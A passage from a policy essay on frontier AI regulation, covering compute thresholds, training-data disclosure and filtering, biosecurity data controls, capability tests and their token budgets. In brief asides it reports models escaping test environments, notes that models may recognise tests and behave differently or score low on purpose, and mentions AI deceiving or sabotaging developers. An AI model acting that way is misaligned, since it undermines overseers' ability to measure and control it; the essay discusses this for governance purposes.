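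California has since proposed changes that bear on both explanations. In November, its Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes dozens of earlier incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The governor's office says the recommendations would expand incident reporting and set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Read literally, that means a compute threshold would no longer decide who must meet the basic standards. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) gives a narrower account, in which the standards apply to major developers of advanced systems, so the scope of any eventual bill is still open.

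OpenAI fell outside SB 53 but is still subject to other laws. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* reports that California's attorney general is suing the company over the attacks. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a frontier law is supposed to make developers take precautions beforehand.

### Whether to lower the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025 and called its threshold of 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point", but warned that it might not cover some powerful models. According to IT之家, the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026. In *AI #173*, Mowshowitz described the developer duties in the policy proposals Anthropic published that month as reasonable but unambitious.

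By October a bill was circulating in Congress that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said Anthropic had written. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that the rules would favour incumbents because large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

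Sacks is right about fixed costs. If compliance costs $2 million, it adds 20% to the cost of a $10 million training run and 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion one. This also limits what one can infer from McCandlish's remark that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic may have more models to report on, but it also has far more money and staff to do it.

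His comparison with the frontier looks weaker since McCandlish disclosed, four days later, that some of the frontier Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is therefore less than ten times below those models, rather than a hundred. The comparison also ignores improvements in training methods. If these reduce the compute needed by a factor of three to six each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 achieves what would have taken between 2.7 × 10^26 and 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023.

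The available forecast also casts doubt on the claim about most of Silicon Valley. On the 2025 projections, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover 165 models at the end of 2028, compared with 81 for a threshold of 10^26. That would be a real burden for regulators, but the number of companies would be smaller because the large laboratories release several models each. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that forecasts based on outside estimates of compute may be too high. However, Sacks did say "eventually", and his claim is more plausible over a longer period. If computing prices fell by 90%, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and many startups could afford one.

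A company-size test would answer much of this objection. Anthropic's recommendation, as IT之家 describes it, applies to large developers, so a startup that crossed 10^25 FLOP would not take on the duties until it grew. The test would give startups little protection if the law set the size limit low or didn't adjust it for inflation. It would also reopen the gap that worried Newsom, because a small company with an unusually dangerous model would be exempt.

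The EU already uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, but the Commission can remove models above it from the strictest class or add models below it. Officials can therefore correct wrongly included or excluded models case by case, though they and developers still have to argue about capabilities in those cases.

On the evidence from Anthropic, 10^25 FLOP is a better first filter than 10^26 for large developers, provided that it mainly triggers reporting and testing duties. The threshold would still need regular revision as training becomes more efficient. If a frontier model took just under 10^26 FLOP to train in December 2026 and efficiency improved sixfold each year, another company could match the model with less than 10^25 FLOP by about March 2028. With a threefold yearly improvement, that would happen around January 2029.

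## Can a law regulate the training data itself?

A compute threshold treats a model trained on virology papers the same as one trained on recipes if both used the same amount of compute. Better data has also probably driven a large share of recent capability gains, so legislators have good reason to consider regulating data directly.

California and the EU require developers to disclose what they trained on, and China limits illegal and politically unwelcome content in training data. Most existing data rules are not aimed at catastrophic harm. Researchers have proposed rules that are, which would keep specific dangerous knowledge out of models or restrict access to the datasets that contain it.

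### Disclosure in California and the EU

California enacted AB 2013 on 28 September 2024, the day before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026 and has no compute threshold. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024), it covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, whether or not they pay. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists exemptions for security, aircraft operation and national defence.

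California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must state whether the datasets include personal information or copyrighted material, according to Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill*. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013* (2025) adds that developers must disclose their use of synthetic data and the dates when they collected their data. The law sets no fines and has been challenged in court. It also does not define "high-level", as Parker notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*.

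The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission published a six-page template for this summary in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's three parts. A developer first identifies itself, the model and the broad types of data. It then lists its sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Finally, it explains how it respected copyright holders' limits on data mining and removed illegal content.

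The duty applied to new models from August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start a year later. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively for published summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Some companies may have been waiting for enforcement to begin.

A regulator could learn very little about dangerous capabilities from either document. Legislators wanted AB 2013 to help consumers compare AI systems, according to Ropple's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models*. The EU summary is meant to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright. Suppose one developer trains on every virology paper it can find, and another removes the papers that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Both could truthfully write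 that they used scientific articles from the public web. The EU's question about illegal content would not reveal this difference, because the papers are legal.

A better disclosure rule could require developers to report what they filtered out, how much they removed, and how they checked that the filter worked. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content but none had given these details. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, said companies keep quiet for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025). A law could require developers to report the details confidentially to a regulator, which would also avoid publishing a list of the most dangerous documents.

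### China's limits on content

China regulates what training data contains. Its standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, covers generative AI services offered to the public, especially those that could shape public opinion. The final text is available in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Before collecting data from a source, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It must check again after collection and discard the source if the share exceeds 5%. It must also filter all its data before training.

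An appendix describes how to assess the result. For each type of data, such as text or images, assessors manually check at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also run keyword searches or classifiers on at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

The standard lists 31 risks in training data and generated content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy violations. None is explicitly about knowledge of weapons, although officials could try to fit it under "endangering national security" or content that other laws prohibit.

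Adding weapons knowledge to the list would not be enough, because a few documents may be enough to teach a model a dangerous technique. The sampling limits suit content that is common in a dataset, such as insults, where a company can tolerate a few that slip through. Suppose 1,000 documents in a dataset of one billion contain seriously dangerous instructions. A random sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.4% chance of including even one, and the dataset could still pass if it did, because up to 160 of the 4,000 items may fail.

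China's standard shows that a government can write numerical rules for training data, but it is less clear whether companies follow them. The standard is a recommended one, as its GB/T label indicates, although it supports the testing and registration of AI services. CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

A companion standard covers pretraining and fine-tuning data. China issued it in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the final text when it published its translation of the draft, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted data security specifications for generative artificial intelligence pre-training*, companies must record the source of every data sample. If an AI model wrote a fine-tuning sample, the record should include the model's version. These records would also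 help control hazardous data, since an investigator could trace a piece of text to its source.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of language models

The best public evidence on whether filtering works comes from O'Brien and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model on 550 billion tokens each. By the usual formula, training each version took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of California's threshold.

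The team wanted the models to learn as little as possible about biological threats. They first used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. They then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of these terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into training. In the full version of the filter, the team used a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to select which of the remaining documents to remove.

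The researchers also tried a stricter filter, which skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had caught. This took out 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of them presumably harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

To avoid handling dangerous material, the team tested the models on harmless facts that people with dangerous expertise also tend to know. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. So the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

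They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

That result is impressive in comparison, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, because the material and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker who could download a suitable dataset would avoid that cost.

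Filtering the training data failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models each paper's abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about text on a subject that had been removed from their training data. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, largely prevented the models from using the abstracts in this way. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

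Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and then trained models from scratch. On a test of harmful knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, filtering removed about a third of what the model knew:

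(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

At that setting, the filter caused no significant loss in coding, prose or general science. The smaller effect may be partly due to a more cautious filter, though the two teams also used different models, data and tests.

Anthropic's team compared several ways to identify harmful documents. A large model that followed written instructions was the most accurate in a preliminary test, but adding it as a second check slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge. The test used AI-written documents, which probably differed too much from real web pages. A law that required developers to use an accurate filter could therefore have little effect unless it also required them to test the finished model.

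More precise filters may do better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to about a 30-fold cut in compute. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exams but lost little of their knowledge of biology.

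If a 7,000-fold reduction held for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, its capability in the filtered subject would match that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A compute threshold would still treat it like an unfiltered model trained with the same compute. But this is a very long extrapolation, since the model would use roughly 250,000 times more compute than Rathi and Radford's largest. That model took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

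In the researchers' experiments, filtering became more effective as models got larger. But they warn that the trend might reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses.

### Biological models and the 10^23 threshold

Some AI models learn from biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. Researchers use them to study disease and design new proteins. Some developers of these models have voluntarily left hazardous data out of training. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) reviews two examples. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded viral proteins, and the model became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model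 was poor at predicting how genetic changes would affect viruses that infect humans.

Some of the ability came back after further training. Several of the same researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses it had not seen and at a task related to how viruses evade immunity. The experiment supports the view that models learn about viruses from viral data, but it also shows why removing the data from one open model gives limited protection while anyone can download the data separately.

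President Biden's 2023 executive order based its reporting threshold on both compute and training data, setting it at 10^26 operations in general but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A lower compute threshold makes sense for specialised models. All of a biological model's training compute can be used to learn biology, while most of a chatbot's is used to learn other subjects, such as law and cooking.

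The trouble is that most biological sequences are harmless. Consider three invented models:

| Model | Training compute | Reportable under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion letters of crop and bacterial DNA | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes |
| 500 million parameters, trained on 50 billion letters of viral data | 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP | No |
| Chatbot with 1% biological sequences in its data | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | No |

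The crop model is probably the safest of the three, but it is the only one the order would have covered. Training the chatbot would have used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP on biological sequences, five times the lower threshold, but the order would not have counted it as a biological model because most of its training data was not biological sequences.

A better trigger would depend on the kind of sequence. A law could require a report whenever a developer trains on more than a certain amount of data about human viruses, whatever else is in the dataset. This would cover the small viral model and exempt the crop model. But regulators would have to define the hazardous data precisely, which is much harder than counting operations.

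### Restricting access to the datasets

Bloomfield and colleagues have attempted such a definition by proposing five Biosecurity Data Levels. They would control data before developers can obtain it, instead of relying on each developer to leave it out of training. At a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where scientists had agreed on early precautions for genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of controlling hazardous data.

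| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with usage records |
| 2 | Traits of virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified users |
| 3 | Traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approved uses, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Altered versions of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than natural ones | Screened users, in a secure environment |

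At the top two levels, scientists would send their code to a protected computer system instead of downloading the data. Staff would check the results before releasing them, and the system could stop scientists from taking away a model trained on the most hazardous data. British and American health researchers already study patient records this way. Training a large AI model would need far more computing power than that research does. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared system so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

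An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal it.

This approach has a practical advantage over controlling compute, because anyone can rent chips, while measuring how changes to a virus affect its behaviour takes a specialised laboratory and a lot of money. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a National Academies report treats data as the leading indicator of new abilities in biological AI and finds that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas. A government that knew which laboratories were producing large new datasets might get some warning of what future models could do.

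The largest gap is that the proposed system covers only newly created data. Scientists have already published many viral sequences, and nobody can recall the copies. How much this matters depends partly on which data is most dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that data linking a virus's sequence to its effects is particularly important, in which case controls on new experiments could still help. But they acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will function from sequences alone. If larger models can do this for more traits, restrictions on new measurements will achieve less.

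A government could control the finished tools instead. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes sorting tools by risk and verifying the users of the riskier ones. This would keep data open and could cover tools trained on data that is already public. But it works best for tools that stay on the developer's servers, because verification does little once people can share copies. Data controls suit open models better, since people can't fine-tune a model on data they can't get.

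### The cost to science

Knowledge about how a virus spreads is useful both for developing vaccines and for planning an attack. Any filter or restriction broad enough to hinder attackers will also hinder some legitimate research.

For language models, a developer could limit this drawback by offering two versions. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a complete one for trusted users. The developer could add the missing material to the filtered model fairly efficiently instead of training a second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a specialised database only when it is working for a trusted user. Here the model's ability to use information in a prompt becomes an advantage. Both options require the developer to keep control of the complete system, so neither helps scientists who rely on open models.

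Access controls could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a contributor at the University of Virginia, raises this concern about the five-level proposal, which the contributor otherwise admires. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But scientists need data most urgently in the first weeks, when officials may not yet know whether an outbreak is significant. Automatically exempting newly discovered human pathogens would be faster, but it would also release some of the data the system is supposed to protect.

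Even without an emergency, committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. The proposed deadlines and appeals are a sensible answer to these problems, if the new board has enough staff to handle both.

Data that is hard to use also holds back science, and much of it is already hard to use. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, writes that American biological data sits in separate, incompatible collections, and proposes managed access as part of the remedy. If a new system required scientists to record their data in a common format, approved researchers might find the data more useful than it is now, but those without approval would still lose out. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes restricting only a narrow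 set of pathogen data. Restrictions are easiest to justify for that data because nearly all other researchers could carry on as before.

### Learning without the forbidden data

A model may acquire a dangerous ability even if its developer removes every obviously dangerous document from the training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in the English documents OpenAI trained it on. If ordinary articles contained fragments of hazardous knowledge, a model could learn from them in the same way, because a filter for whole documents would leave those articles in.

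A capable model might also deduce information that was filtered out of its training data. Someone who knows a lot of chemistry can often work out a missing step, and future models will be better at chemistry. Filtering makes this harder when the missing information was discovered by experiment, because reasoning can't replace the measurement. It helps much less when the model can deduce the information from textbooks that the developer wants to keep in the training data.

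Synthetic data can also undermine a filter. A developer who removes hazardous web pages may put the same knowledge back by training on text from an unfiltered model. Filtering the synthetic text would help if the classifier recognises hazardous ideas when they are reworded. AI models may also make it cheaper to write the specialised material that an attacker needs for fine-tuning, which would weaken the argument that such data is too expensive to get.

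A model with a search tool can look up information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This is partly convincing, but finding a paper is the easy part for a novice, who may need much more help to understand it, combine it with others and fix mistakes. Rathi and Radford reply that a filtered model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which would give monitoring systems more chances to detect misuse. That helps when a company runs the model on its own servers and monitors them, but not when an attacker runs it on their own computer.

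Filtering is still useful. It takes little compute, works before anyone can use the model, and remains in place when someone downloads the parameters. Other safeguards for open models are much easier to remove. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of an open model it released in 2025, according to Fortune. A law could reasonably require such filtering from developers who plan to publish a model's parameters, along with a test of the finished model to check whether the filtering worked. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier-sized model, so legislators should not treat filtering as a substitute for other precautions.

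### Risks that no dataset contains

Rules on training data work best when a danger depends on precise knowledge that few documents contain and that is hard to rediscover. This describes some biological dangers well, but not most of the other dangers that frontier laws address.

Hacking is the clearest example. A model finds security flaws by reading code carefully and noticing mistakes, which is also how it helps programmers. A developer could remove published descriptions of attacks from the training data, but reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks would still improve the skills an attacker needs. To keep a model from learning to hack, a developer would probably have to remove so much code that the model would be useless for software work.

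Filtering also seems poor at changing how a model tends to behave. Other researchers have trained models on data with less toxic and harmful text, and those models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs specific facts to answer a technical question, but no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. Some exposure to bad behaviour may even help it learn what to refuse.

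Chen and colleagues address the fear that developers will lose control of an AI system. They suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers, so that models would be less able and less inclined to do so. This may be worth trying, but their experiments tested only knowledge about weapons. A model could also work out how to mislead its developers on its own if it can plan, write software and understand people, which are abilities that customers pay for.

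## Can a law be based on what a model can do?

Rules on training data can do little about hacking, because a model learns the skill from ordinary programming data. A legislature could instead set a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which extra duties begin. For example, any developer whose model can break into a well-defended network would have to take certain precautions, regardless of the data and compute used to train it.

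At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies similarly committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. Koessler and colleagues noted that companies were increasingly defining such limits by capability. Each company interprets its own commitment, but a regulator must be able to apply a legal threshold to a company that disagrees.

### From a harm to a duty

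To write a capability threshold, legislators name a harm, describe an ability that would enable it, choose tests for that ability, decide which result meets the threshold, and specify the duties that follow.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 matched particular abilities to particular safeguards, and the company handles biology the same way in Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. The harm in question is a biological weapon, and the ability is giving a malicious person help they could not find elsewhere, known as "uplift". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that the company's assessments show it could give such a person significant uplift. Anthropic therefore screens biological requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. It wants to widen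 access for legitimate researchers through better classifiers and trusted-access programmes.

"Significant" is a judgement rather than a score. Anthropic can work with that because it makes the judgement itself, but a law that fines companies needs something more definite. Koessler and colleagues suggest deriving the level from an acceptable amount of risk. They give compute, capability and risk thresholds separate jobs:

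| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations used in training | What a model can do in tests | Likelihood and severity of harm |
| When the figure is available | Before training | Once there is a model to test | After testing, with estimates about attackers and safeguards |
| Suitable job | Selecting models for a closer look | Deciding when a developer must add safeguards | Helping to set the capability threshold |

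Suppose a legislature decides that no model may raise the yearly chance that a novice carries out a deadly attack with a virus by more than 0.1 percentage points. If 50 novices try each year, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.05% a year. The threshold would then be a tripling of each novice's chance, which would raise the yearly risk to about 0.15%.

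These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If 500 novices try each year instead of 50, the model is allowed to raise each one's chance by only a fifth. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not to dictate them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises adding a margin of safety and settling for "good, not perfect" thresholds. That is sensible, although a wider margin also catches more harmless models.

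Raman and colleagues also advise regulators to measure increases in risk against an appropriate base case. For uplift, the choice of base case can decide which companies the law covers. If regulators compare a new model with every tool already on the market, the first company to release a dangerous model effectively exempts its competitors, because their models add nothing new. If regulators compare it with internet search alone, all the models stay covered, even after an open model has made the ability so common that restricting the others achieves little. Internet search is the better base case for a trigger, because an agency can relax duties that have become pointless.

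### What a capability trigger gets right

A capability trigger would cover the hypothetical virus model that SB 1047 would not have covered, and exclude the large, harmless chatbot that the bill would have covered. It would also cover a frontier model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if it had one of the listed abilities. Better training methods and distillation would not make the threshold less effective over time, because the same test would apply however little compute was used to train a model.

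But a capability threshold applies to a small model only if somebody tests it. Thousands of companies train or fine-tune models, and making the developer of a translation app hire virologists to test its model would be wasteful. A legislature could ask small developers to run a cheap automated test and require expensive tests only if the model scores well. It could also look for other warning signs, such as training on data about human viruses.

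### Waiting for the results

By the time a model can be tested, thieves may already be able to steal its parameters, and staff may be using it. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, thinks a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that a compute figure can give this warning, but calls it a screen rather than a definition of risk.

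One remedy is to use both kinds of threshold at different stages. A compute threshold could require security measures and a testing plan before training, and a capability threshold could govern release and internal use. This works well for large models but not for a small model that turns out to be dangerous, because its developer would have had no reason to secure it.

Developers can also test unfinished versions, but later training may make the results out of date. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. A test of only the earlier version would not have shown this, so a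 law based on capabilities would need to require new tests after substantial further training and define how much training counts as substantial.

### How hard the testers try

AISI also showed that a test's result can depend heavily on how many tokens an AI agent is allowed to use. An agent reads and writes tokens as it works, and testers usually stop it after a set number. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models on hacking tasks and estimated the length of task, in skilled human time, at which each model had an 80% chance of success. For the leading models, that length was roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

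If a law applied to models that could handle eight-hour hacking tasks, it would cover the same model only when tested on the larger budget. A developer could avoid the law by testing on the smaller budget, without falsifying anything.

Small token budgets lower the results because longer tasks take more tokens, so the longest tasks are cut off first. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. One of the practice networks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

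Newer models also gain more from large token budgets than older ones. AISI estimated that, among models released over the preceding year, hacking ability improved about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator who tested only with the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' abilities and how fast they were improving.

Extra tokens help more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five tests outside cybersecurity, with larger token budgets than usual. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and by about as much on only 12 problems from a very hard mathematics set. The gain was about one point or less on two software engineering tests, where testers already allow many tokens, and negligible on a medical test.

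The link between spending and performance varies even within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that models solved more of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as spending rose. On BOTS v1, which tests defensive work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score but cost less than some of its rivals.

A model's score also depends on whether it gets feedback during the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 when they didn't. Testers should copy the conditions of the misuse they fear, which means giving immediate feedback in a test of hacking but not in a test of growing a virus. For open models, realistic testing also includes fine-tuning.

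AISI wants evaluators to publish scores across a range of token budgets instead of a single number. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by finding the point where more tokens stop helping a model solve harder tasks. A law could require developers to keep raising the budget until scores level off, but on AISI's hacking tasks this might have taken a long time. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

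Basing the budget on what an attacker could afford would be easier. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, an attempt with 50 million tokens costs $100, well within a criminal's means. Running all 71 of AISI's hacking tasks five times each would cost at most $35,500, a trivial sum for a frontier laboratory. If the law stated the budget in dollars, the number of tokens would rise automatically as prices fell. Legislators could set a second, larger budget to represent a hostile government.

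Developers still have an incentive to make their models score low on capability tests. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar problem with risk thresholds, which may encourage artificially low risk estimates. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a low score is weaker evidence of a model's capabilities than a high one. A law therefore also has to specify who may run the tests and what access they get.

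### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when the leading models solve nearly all of it. Saturation doesn't matter much if the threshold is below the top of the scale, because a model with a near-perfect score has clearly crossed it. It is a problem when developers use easy tests to show that a model is safe. Once every frontier model scores near the top, the test can't show that any of them is safe or which is the most dangerous.

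Some tests of biology and hacking are already becoming too easy for leading models. These models outperform experts on published tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and a model has now completed both of AISI's practice networks for hacking. METR's review of Anthropic had a related problem, because its main index measures tasks that are easy to check.

Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but they are slow and expensive to make. To establish that a task takes a skilled person three weeks, someone may have to spend three weeks doing it. Harder tests also take far more tokens to run. On MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

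A legislature should therefore leave specific tests out of the statute. It could describe the ability, such as taking over a defended company network without human help, and have an agency choose and replace the tests. This would keep the law current but give the agency a lot of discretion. If a model saturates a test and nobody can build a harder one in time, the agency could, as a precaution, presume that the model has crossed the threshold until its developer shows otherwise.

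### From test scores to real harm

Although limited testing budgets make models look weaker than they are, written tests can exaggerate the danger they pose. A model that answers virology questions better than an expert may still be little help to a beginner doing laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help novices do biology in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from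 its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in for the virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

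The AI group did better on some lesser measures. About 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Across four of the tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

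The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology tests did not give novices a large advantage in mid-2025. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even if ten people in the AI group and five in the other had completed them, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

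Whether an effect of this size matters depends on the threshold. The best estimate, 1.4, is well below the threshold of 3 in the earlier invented example, but above the threshold of 1.2 that would apply if 500 novices tried each year. The plausible range includes no effect, so the trial could not show whether the models had crossed the stricter threshold.

The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. Anthropic released Fable 5 about ten months after the trial ended, and its assessment of significant uplift suggests that the mid-2025 results are out of date. That assessment is a company's judgement about its own product, not a second trial, but Anthropic had little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that obliged it to turn customers away. A better model could also remove some of the obstacles in the trial, such as incorrect sequences, though not others, such as unsteady hands.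 Because the trial used novices, it can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

Repeating the trial with every new model would be too slow. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last session. Regulators could instead pay for one large trial every year or two and use it to learn which cheaper tests predict success in the laboratory. Counting how many steps each participant completes, instead of only who finishes, would give more information from the same number of people. Between trials, developers would have to rely on the cheaper tests with a margin of safety.

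### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government acted against two models because of what it thought they could do, though it had no settled standard for judging this. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models.

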